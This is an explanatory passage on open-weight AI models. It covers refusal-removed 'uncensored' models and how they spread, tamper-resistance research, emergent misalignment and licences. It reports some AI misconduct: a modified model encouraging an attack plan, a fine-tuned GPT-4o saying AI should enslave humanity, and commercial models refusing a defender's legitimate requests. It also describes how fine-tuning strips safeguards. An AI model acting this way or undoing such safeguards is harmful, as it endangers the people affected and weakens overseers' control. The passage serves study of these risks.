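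GPT-4o's defenders seldom discussed switching to another model. Wu found that alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3 per cent of interpretable posts. Lai explains that many users saw the companion and the model as the same thing, so a persona copied into another company's chatbot would have been a different person. Posts under the hashtag may also undercount users who switched, because people who had found a replacement had less reason to keep posting. About 3.5 per cent of posts that made a demand called for long-term preservation or independent use, including the release of GPT-4o's weights. With the weights, users could have run and modified the model themselves.

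### Who can end the dispute

Jailbreakers reject limits that the developer wants to keep and companion users defend behaviour that it wants to change, but the groups overlap. In Wu's data, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed interventions such as tighter safety restrictions and the routing of sensitive conversations. *The GPT-4o Shock* quotes a Japanese user who pushed ChatGPT until it showed a red warning. The user expected a ban and typed a dramatic farewell, and said that when nothing happened, they and ChatGPT "laughed together".

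The groups have different kinds of power, however. Jailbreakers don't need the provider's agreement. One person who finds a gap can share it with thousands, and the provider has to find and close it without blocking too many legitimate requests. Even if the provider patches each method, jailbreaking can continue because users still want what the model is meant to refuse.

Companion users need the provider to keep running their model. No prompt can bring it back once the company stops, so they depend on public pressure. That pressure worked in August 2025, when paying customers complained about a sudden change, but failed six months later. By then OpenAI had given notice and offered warmer models, and most people had moved to GPT-5.2. Any of these could have weakened the campaign, and the available studies cannot separate their effects.

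OpenAI responded much as the carmakers had. It tolerated users' attachment to GPT-4o for a while by restoring the model to subscribers, then offered a replacement. Unlike the carmakers, who had to wait until farmers preferred tractors, OpenAI could withdraw the old model once it decided that enough users had moved on.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT did not produce closure in Pinch and Bijker's sense, because one group still saw a problem. The campaign's posts peaked around the retirement and then declined slowly. OpenAI's statement that its improvements were now in place was an attempt at rhetorical closure, like the promise that the Facile bicycle was safe, and the campaigners did not accept it. Their objection may fade as they find other models or stop posting, but silence would not mean they agreed.

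Control over a hosted model also makes its provider an obvious target for anyone more powerful. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but did not have the final say. The government only had to pressure one company to cut off every user of the model, which would not have worked on people who already had the weights on their own computers.

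## How modified models stay in circulation

Soon after someone publishes a modified open-weight model, other people copy and republish it, so nobody can cut off all its users as the US government did with Fable 5. Researchers have measured this copying most closely for models whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed. The people who make these versions usually call them "uncensored".

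Several people often handle a modified model before anyone chats with it. Its maker uploads it to a registry, a site or service that stores models and delivers them on request. Redistributors convert it into formats that run on ordinary computers and republish it. Programmers then build it into applications, whose users may not know where the model came from.

### Counting refusal-removed models

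For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 repositories, the pages where uploaders keep a model's files. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30 per cent as false matches, leaving 12,360 published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These comprised 3,471 original refusal-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies (mostly quantised versions), 547 merges and 178 datasets.

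A keyword search finds only models labelled as uncensored, and nobody checked GPT-5's sorting. The company also counted repositories instead of distinct models, so the same weights in two repositories count twice.

Other researchers used different criteria for which models to count. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, but the search terms included "roleplay", and a role-play model may still refuse many requests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, inferred 11,598 uncensored models from links between models and their training datasets. Their total includes models that nobody had trained to refuse requests, one of which had almost 20 million downloads. The three totals therefore can't be compared to show growth.

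Modified models are also downloaded little compared with the rest of Hugging Face. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million by itself.

A model may still refuse requests despite its label, so Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgements of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. About 3 per cent of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, which the unmodified models never produced.

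The gap is wide enough to show that the modifications generally work. The 80 per cent figure is less reliable as an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj chose a large, recent model from each family rather than sampling at random. The test also measured whether models were willing to answer, and their answers can still be wrong or useless.

### Makers and redistributors

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 makers of refusal-removed models, 61 per cent of whom had published just one. Automation raised their combined monthly output from about 89 originals to about 338. They use whatever good parent models are available. Chinese models accounted for 1 per cent of new repositories in early 2024 and 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the wide availability of Qwen. If one developer stopped releasing weights, these makers could still modify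 other companies' models.

Taking down a repository removes the original model from its best-known address, but it may not stop the maker. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October Hugging Face took down a model that had its refusals removed and was marketed for cyberattacks. The maker's other models stayed up, including another version of the same parent model. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes a similar result with sexual image models, where most of the uploaders still seemed to have accounts after the site removed some or all of their content.

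Taking down a model also doesn't remove its copies. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original, and at least 1,011 accounts that publish them. Only 24 per cent of makers also redistribute. A redistributor can take a maker's public files, convert them and upload the result without contacting the maker. The most prolific redistributor runs a partly automated service and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. Another has published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 appear in the 10a Labs count. Redistributors at that scale mostly treat a refusal-removed model as another file to convert, and they judge the result by whether it runs.

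The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged just under two. Some may have no copies at all, and a takedown could make those hard to find, though popular models are much better protected.

Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, and the owner of one describes himself as part of the team behind another. 10a Labs therefore calls redistribution the bottleneck in the supply. Removing a few of these accounts would affect far more copies than removing the same number of makers of modified models.

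One of the three redistributors, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. That removed 11 per cent of the known copies, and anyone who had linked to them needed a new source. 10a Labs says the models persist as downstream copies, but it doesn't count them. The claim is likely true, since people who had downloaded the models kept their files and most of the originals came from other accounts. Anyone who still has an original can also quantise it again, so another redistributor could replace the missing copies fairly easily.

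Having many copies also does not necessarily mean having many users. In Sokhansanj's data, quantised versions made up 47.5 per cent of repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads. These figures exclude about a third of the repositories, which had unclear labels. Five accounts served 60.6 per cent of all tracked downloads, so taking down a popular repository could inconvenience many people even if the model survives elsewhere.

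### What happens when a registry removes models

Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, a third of the total, on five other hosting platforms. Smaller platforms often mirror Hugging Face to enlarge their catalogues, so a refusal-removed model can spread without anyone at the new site choosing it. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed copies answered almost as many harmful requests as the models they came from, 68 per cent compared with 72 per cent.

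In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban image models made to reproduce the likeness of real people, and it deleted at least 50,000. It had given uploaders short notice, and users organised on Discord to save what they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. Many had names such as "Test model", and a separate website listed what each one really was.

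About a tenth of the deleted models had resurfaced where a reporter could trace them, and others may have survived in private collections. But the ban did stop casual visitors from finding a model by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. The vast majority of the models depicted famous women, the kind of people Winner worried about. The models were taken down because payment processors objected.

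### Applications built on the copies

10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a model whose refusal behaviour has been removed. Of these, 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools and another 16 per cent were document-processing programs.

Programmers seem to choose models for convenience. One family of models powers 30 per cent of the applications, largely because a popular registry lets programmers install it with a single command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention that registry, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the rise began before automation multiplied the supply of models. 10a Labs concludes that ease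 of installation matters more than the number of models. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but people were also building more AI applications of every kind in those years.

If that registry dropped the family, new installations would fail until someone pointed the application to another source. Existing installations would keep using the copy on the user's computer. Some applications also run as bots on the messaging service Telegram, where users install no model and depend on whoever operates the bot.

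10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud or malware, or for content that exploits the lack of refusals. It classed the other 75 per cent as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents would count as ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 GitHub applications and judged 14 of them malicious, about 6 per cent. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and most of the rest had benign purposes. Lin's team had searched only for model names, whereas 10a Labs also searched for terms describing applications, which may have turned up more programs advertised as hacking tools. The malicious share evidently depends on the search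 terms and the definition of malicious. Neither figure measures how many people use these programs, and most seem obscure. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, or around seven each.

Companies use the same channels as hobbyists. 10a Labs describes a company selling access to AI models that commissioned a refusal-removed model from a well-known maker. Redistributors then published 73 copies, so dropping the product would not take the model out of circulation. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that on 31 August a Californian startup launched a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards, the same month the original came out. Lin and colleagues studied an erotic role-play service that had renamed its two refusal-removed models, apparently to hide their origin from users.

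### Neutral tool or hazard

People who remove refusals from AI models tend to describe the modified models as neutral. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, the developer of a program for removing refusals compares an AI model to a search engine, which people can use in many ways. He objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and fears that power will become permanently entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models. He told Stokel-Walker that removing the refusals turns a model into "an answering machine", which implies that a refusal is a malfunction.

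His complaint about who decides is the stronger part of the argument, and OpenAI's hard rules are an example of what he objects to. The claim of neutrality is harder to defend for the whole group, because some makers advertise their models for particular uses. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative whose uploader described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity".

Counterterrorism researchers have shown Congress the hazard they see in these models. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reports that at a closed session in April 2026 the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress, and it answered in under three seconds. The committee warned afterwards, in *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), that extremists were increasingly turning to such models. At a second demonstration in September, a congressional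 staffer obtained a plan for an attack and then asked the model whether to go through with it, and NCITE reports that it answered, "Yes, you should."

Sam Hunter, who helps lead NCITE's work on the subject, told NPR that this encouragement worries him more than the information, especially if the user has no other social connections. Search engines don't offer such encouragement, so comparing chatbots with them doesn't address his concern. The demonstrations show that the models are easy to get and will produce the plans, but not whether the plans would work or how much they add to what a determined person could find elsewhere. Public evidence that terrorists have used such models is mostly anecdotal, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives.

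Security researchers value some of the same models for their work. The head of Alice, a company that tests AI systems for developers, told NPR that models without guardrails can help to catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Hunter himself said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an AI agent's break-in to its systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that commercial models' guardrails blocked the company's requests for help, so it turned to an open-weight model. The incident is a good argument for models that will help defenders, but less so for models that will help anyone with any request.

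Hugging Face, which hosts models, prohibits those designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a maker can remove a model's refusals without designing it for either purpose. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks and left others up. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the finished models to everybody is different. A researcher whose work helped to make refusal removal possible told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." The developer who spoke to NPR has no such doubts, and is working to keep his program available in case platforms start taking the models down.

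## How well trained-in behaviour survives modification

People who remove a model's refusals usually don't have to teach it anything new, because post-training leaves most of the knowledge from pretraining in place. A capability is suppressed if the model can do the task but its developer has trained it to refuse, and absent if the model never learned the task.

A model trained to refuse questions about poisons and a model that never learned about them both give a would-be poisoner no useful help, and testing the released versions may not reveal the difference. But the refusal is easier to undo by changing the weights, because the model can already answer the questions. To add missing knowledge, whoever does the training must first find a large amount of it, without too many mistakes.

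Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training can recover them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) cites a related finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself, adds that researchers could discover how shallow refusals are only because they had open weights to study.

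### Losing refusals by accident

A modified model may answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, whether or not the person who modified it intended this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) classes tampering as malicious or accidental according to that person's intent. Someone who removes refusals on purpose will check that they are gone. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer conversations to improve customer service may never ask it anything dangerous, and so may not notice that it has stopped refusing.

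In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning safety-trained models on harmless data could unintentionally weaken their refusals. This data doesn't encourage a model to help with harm, but ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect refusals, and they seem to be among the easier behaviours to disturb.

Later studies found the same weakness in newer safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. They applied it to knowledge of dangerous biology, then trained the model further on general Wikipedia text. The protection soon failed, even though they had not chosen the text for its biology content.

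Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion weights. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the response was. Harmless fine-tuning raised the scores but hardly affected the models' general abilities. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after modifications intended to make it harmful.

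The 0.35 figure probably overstates the harm from a typical accident. For each kind of modification, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model's abilities largely intact. This is a sensible way to imitate an attacker, who would also look for the worst result. But a company training a customer service model would more likely choose the settings that gave the best customer service.

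Accidental losses are also hard to count. Someone who unknowingly weakens a model's refusals won't label the model "uncensored", so a keyword search like the one 10a Labs ran on Hugging Face would miss it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave what the researchers called misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. In some of these answers it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

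A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change. A model trained on the same flawed code showed little or no change when the user in the examples had asked for the code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. It seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant deceiving the person it is supposed to help, as though the model learned something about what sort of assistant it was.

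The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The 20 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. The rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set that the team had fixed in advance. The effect was also weaker in the open-weight models they tried. The altered GPT-4o still refused most plainly harmful requests, so a developer who checked only whether a fine-tuned model still refused such requests would probably have passed it.

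### Measuring durability

Tamper resistance is the degree to which trained-in behaviour survives later changes to the weights. One way to measure it is to keep training the model, test it at intervals, and record how much training it takes for a test score to cross a threshold set beforehand. If s(t) is the score after t training steps and c is the threshold, then the safeguard's durability is

T = the smallest t for which s(t) ≥ c

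A step is one adjustment of the model's weights, made after the software processes a batch of examples. Researchers also measure training in examples, tokens, computing time or money, and these units are easy to confuse. In O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs, each step covered 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so 10,000 steps come to at most 328 million tokens, which fits their reported total of about 305 million.

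T also depends on who does the training. A clumsy attempt to undo a safeguard takes longer than a skilled one, which makes the safeguard look stronger. A developer needs to know the smallest T that anyone could achieve, but testers can only try some of the possible methods, so a better method may always lower the published number.

Hossain and colleagues instead limit the effort spent on modifying a model and ask how harmful it can become. They count only modified versions that keep at least 90 per cent of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the results can mislead, because a model that has lost much of its ability may agree to everything and still be of little use to a criminal. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent on the knowledge test.

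### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can try to make safeguards last by simulating tampering during training and rewarding the model for keeping them. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences. In their review of open-weight risk management, Casper and colleagues note that the papers introducing these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams have tested the defences, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps.

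The two figures are in different units, which exaggerates the gap. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Hossain and colleagues cite the same review but give both figures in steps, which makes the early claims look less accurate than they do in the review. Their own results are better evidence that those claims were too optimistic, because they tested many defences in the same way.

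Five of the 21 models tested were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had already added defences. At least one modification raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving most of its abilities. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

One of the defended versions used TAR, a well-known method that simulates tampering during training. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but even before any tampering it scored only about 18 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Eight points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's knowledge and reduced the harm caused by benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. It made no difference against deliberate tampering,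 where the average was 0.85 with or without it.

The team itself then applied seven defences to three models. No defence withstood the full set of modifications while preserving the model's abilities. TAR lowered the average score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some of these methods were designed for milder conditions, so the researchers also ran a weaker test of two of them, with at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. In the full-strength test, every score was 0.82 or higher. The weaker test looks more like a company training on data that contains a few bad examples than somebody determined to remove refusals, so defences of this kind may be more useful for preventing accidental loss of refusals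 than deliberate removal.

Larger models did no better. In a preliminary trial, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93 after a modification that had brought the 8-billion version to 0.83. Post-training had no consistent effect either. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were slightly less harmful than versions with only pretraining, while post-trained Llama 3 models were slightly more harmful. The two kinds of Llama model refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones wrote better answers, including to harmful requests.

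### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring a capability by removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, and were kept. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In a more lenient version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and readmitted those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

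The team tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46 per cent, when guessing should score 25, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

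The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted more than ten times as much training as earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. The training ended at 10,000 steps, so the experiment did not establish how many steps would overcome the filtering, and a different method might need fewer than 10,000.

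The table compares filtering with circuit breaking in these experiments.

| What the researchers did | Model with filtered training data | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it further on unrelated text | Still lacked the knowledge | Protection soon failed |
| Trained it further on relevant biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Used the passage to answer | Mostly failed to answer |
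| Combined further training with such a passage | Answered | Answered |

The two safeguards have different weaknesses, and a model with both resisted some attacks better than a model with either alone. Both safeguards failed the last test in the table, whether used alone or together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help, which limits the added danger. This argument is reasonable for a single abstract but weaker for a search through hundreds of papers. Human experts are better than novices at such searches, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether large models with knowledge of a field are likewise better at them than large models without it.

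Ten thousand steps is also not much of a barrier in itself. The longest runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They put more hope in the shortage of good training data. The biology data and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it someone would need.

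The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. This helped little and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Filtering training data can remove factual knowledge, but much intended behaviour doesn't depend on facts. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn a propensity, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, from almost any text because it requires no precise knowledge. Knowledge of how to modify a virus, by contrast, comes from a small set of documents that a developer can leave out. If they are right, filtering could support a rule against helping with biological weapons, but it couldn't keep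 a role-play model from writing scenes its developer dislikes.

O'Brien and colleagues' evidence comes from small models not trained to hold conversations, and from one area of biology. Thinking Machines Lab raises the possibility that a model with strong general reasoning could work out what the filter removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. After the same training to stop refusing, gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. This result differs from O'Brien's, perhaps because halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from.

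### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that the refusals of gpt-oss would not last, and wanted to know what the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could do after a capable adversary had modified it. Most developers had instead judged the risk of an open-weight release by how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they made a version of the model that almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its scientific ability. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI did not release any of them.

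On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored higher than human experts. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training in that skill.

OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with its hosted model o3, because it had already judged o3 to fall below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two scored about the same. The version trained for hacking also scored lower than o3. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities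 of existing open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with other open-weight models was uneven. They did not give models such as DeepSeek R1 the same harmful training, so they underestimated what those models could become and probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. This made OpenAI's conclusion more cautious. Judging a model only by how much it adds to what is already available is more questionable. Released weights cannot be withdrawn, so the baseline can rise with every release, and ten developers could each add a small amount of risk and all pass.

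### What newer releases do

Casper and colleagues looked for similar tests in the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported any test of deliberately modified versions. The documentation for six of the ten families mentioned safety in the choice or preparation of training data, sometimes in only a sentence. None of the documentation mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may take measures they don't document, but outsiders have no way to judge those measures.

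Thinking Machines Lab followed OpenAI's example in July 2026 by publishing an account of how it tested the safety of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and used fine-tuning to find out how dangerous the models could be made. One of the four, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lab concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

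OpenAI again uses this standard, but calls it "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. It recommends offering hosted fine-tuning before releasing weights, so that the developer can see what people do with a model while it can still withdraw access.

Other developers have released more capable models with weaker protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's model can build complete cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, and Anthropic can run filters on its hosted Claude models that cannot be enforced on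 an open-weight model. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and, according to the researchers, ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

Z.AI had helped write the risk management framework for open-weight models that Tse and colleagues published the same year, which suggests that knowing about the problem doesn't ensure stronger safeguards. Whether GLM-5.3's safeguards survive retraining matters little if simple techniques usually defeat them, because few attackers would need to retrain the model. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use the same capabilities to secure their systems.

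### Unsolved technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which concern whether the behaviour developers train into a model can last. They expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful modification sufficiently burdensome, but nobody knows whether that is achievable. Even a safeguard that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars in computing to overcome, and it is unclear whether needing good data adds a serious obstacle.

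Some capabilities may be impossible to leave out without losing useful ones. Defenders and attackers both need the skill of finding security flaws, so a filter that removed it would hurt both. Researchers also can't yet predict which capabilities will emerge from a given body of text. A model might combine information from documents that each looked harmless into something dangerous, and a developer might discover this only after an expensive training run.

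Most tests cover fine-tuning, but people who republish models also merge and quantise them. Studies have found that both operations can damage a model's safety, but Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested them as attacks on safeguards built to resist tampering. Any damage from quantisation would usually be accidental. Developers can also add watermarks, hidden signals that let people recognise a model's output, but quantisation, fine-tuning or merging can make current watermarks undetectable.

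Even a good test of a parent model doesn't cover its derivatives. Hugging Face hosts millions of models and receives new ones every day, and a tampering test is expensive because it involves retraining the model. No system exists for testing derivatives at that scale. Casper and colleagues write that private companies have little incentive to build stronger safeguards, and that the work is risky for researchers because any safeguard they produce will resist only a limited amount of modification.

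## Licences, platform rules and legal duties

Developers who can't build lasting safeguards into a model's weights can still set licence terms for its use. Hosting sites add their own rules, and governments pass laws. Licences, platform rules and laws differ in whom they bind, how breaches are detected and what consequences follow.

| | Whom it binds | How a breach comes to light | What can follow |
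|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Anyone who uses or passes on the model under its terms | The rights holder has to find it | The user loses permission; the rights holder can demand removal or sue |
| Platform rules | People who upload to that platform | Users report it, or the platform checks | The platform removes the model or closes the account |
| Law | Whoever a statute covers, such as a model's provider or a person who publishes an image | Victims complain, or a regulator investigates | Regulators can impose fines, and courts can punish offenders |

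### Permissive and restrictive licences

The MIT licence, one of the most common on Hugging Face, is permissive, meaning that it lets anyone use, alter and sell a work "without limitation" as long as they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Google's licence for its Gemma models, as Laufer and colleagues quoted it in 2025, also allowed changes but ruled out certain uses, including sexual chatbots. Anyone who published a derivative had to give recipients "a copy of this Agreement", so the restrictions were supposed to bind later users too. A hobbyist could therefore build an erotic role-play model from an MIT-licensed model without breaking its licence, but not from Gemma.

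Someone who breaks a licence's conditions may lose all the permission it gave. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Court of Milan ruling on a permissive software licence. The court held that failing to meet the conditions ended the permission retroactively, which made commercial distribution copyright infringement. This reasoning may not carry over to models, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, which no person wrote. If copyright doesn't protect them, a developer has to rely on contract, as Ford did with its dealers, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

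Some developers get that agreement by gating a model, which means that users must accept conditions or share some information before downloading it from its official page. Gated models received about 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Gating does not affect anyone who downloads the same weights from a redistributor's page.

### How restrictions drop away

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. In 85 per cent of pairs, the child had the same licence as its parent. The researchers could arrange the 20 most common licences in a single order so that 84 per cent of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, compared with about half if the changes were random. Most of the licences for Gemma and for Meta's Llama models came early in this order, and Apache 2.0 came later. Makers who replaced Gemma's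 licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts how a model is used. These changes appear to break Gemma's terms, which require derivatives to carry the same agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and habit influence makers more than the threat of legal action does.

Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from datasets and models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub, checking the licence at each link. AI-specific licences often prohibit uses such as surveillance. Where a model had such a licence, only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application kept an AI-specific licence, and 78 per cent ended in a permissive one. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the AI-specific terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by much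 the same team, found that 35.5 per cent of model-to-application steps replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

These figures probably overstate how often programmers break a licence, because both audits mainly compared labels. An application's label normally covers its own code, and a program that fetches StarCoder from its official page doesn't republish the model or change its terms. According to the 2025 audit, an application's code may have a different licence if the developer also includes the model's terms. The audits still show that someone who reads only the application's label won't learn that some uses of the model inside it are forbidden.

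Makers often fail to meet even the mildest licence conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that 95.8 per cent of the permissively labelled models it examined lacked the full licence text, which their licences require. Adding a text file takes almost no effort. People who leave it out are unlikely to have rejected Gemma's list of forbidden uses after studying it, so much of the non-compliance may be carelessness rather than protest.

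Carelessness with licences is also hard to catch. Software companies have programs that trace the licences of every component in a product, but Jewitt and colleagues found none that could follow a licence from a dataset through a model to an application. They warn rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". A developer that published its weights to win users also has little to gain from suing hobbyists who share them.

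Longpre and colleagues seem to describe the opposite trend, writing in a chart caption that open licences are losing downloads, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies. Both findings could be true, because Laufer and colleagues counted licence changes between parent models and their derivatives, while Longpre and colleagues counted downloads. Suppose people download a parent with a use policy a million times and each of its 100 derivatives 1,000 times. If 15 derivatives switch to a permissive licence, their makers are moving in the direction Laufer and colleagues describe, yet 98.6 per cent of the family's downloads still come with the policy. If the parent then becomes more popular, the policy's share of all downloads on the site can rise while derivatives keep dropping it.

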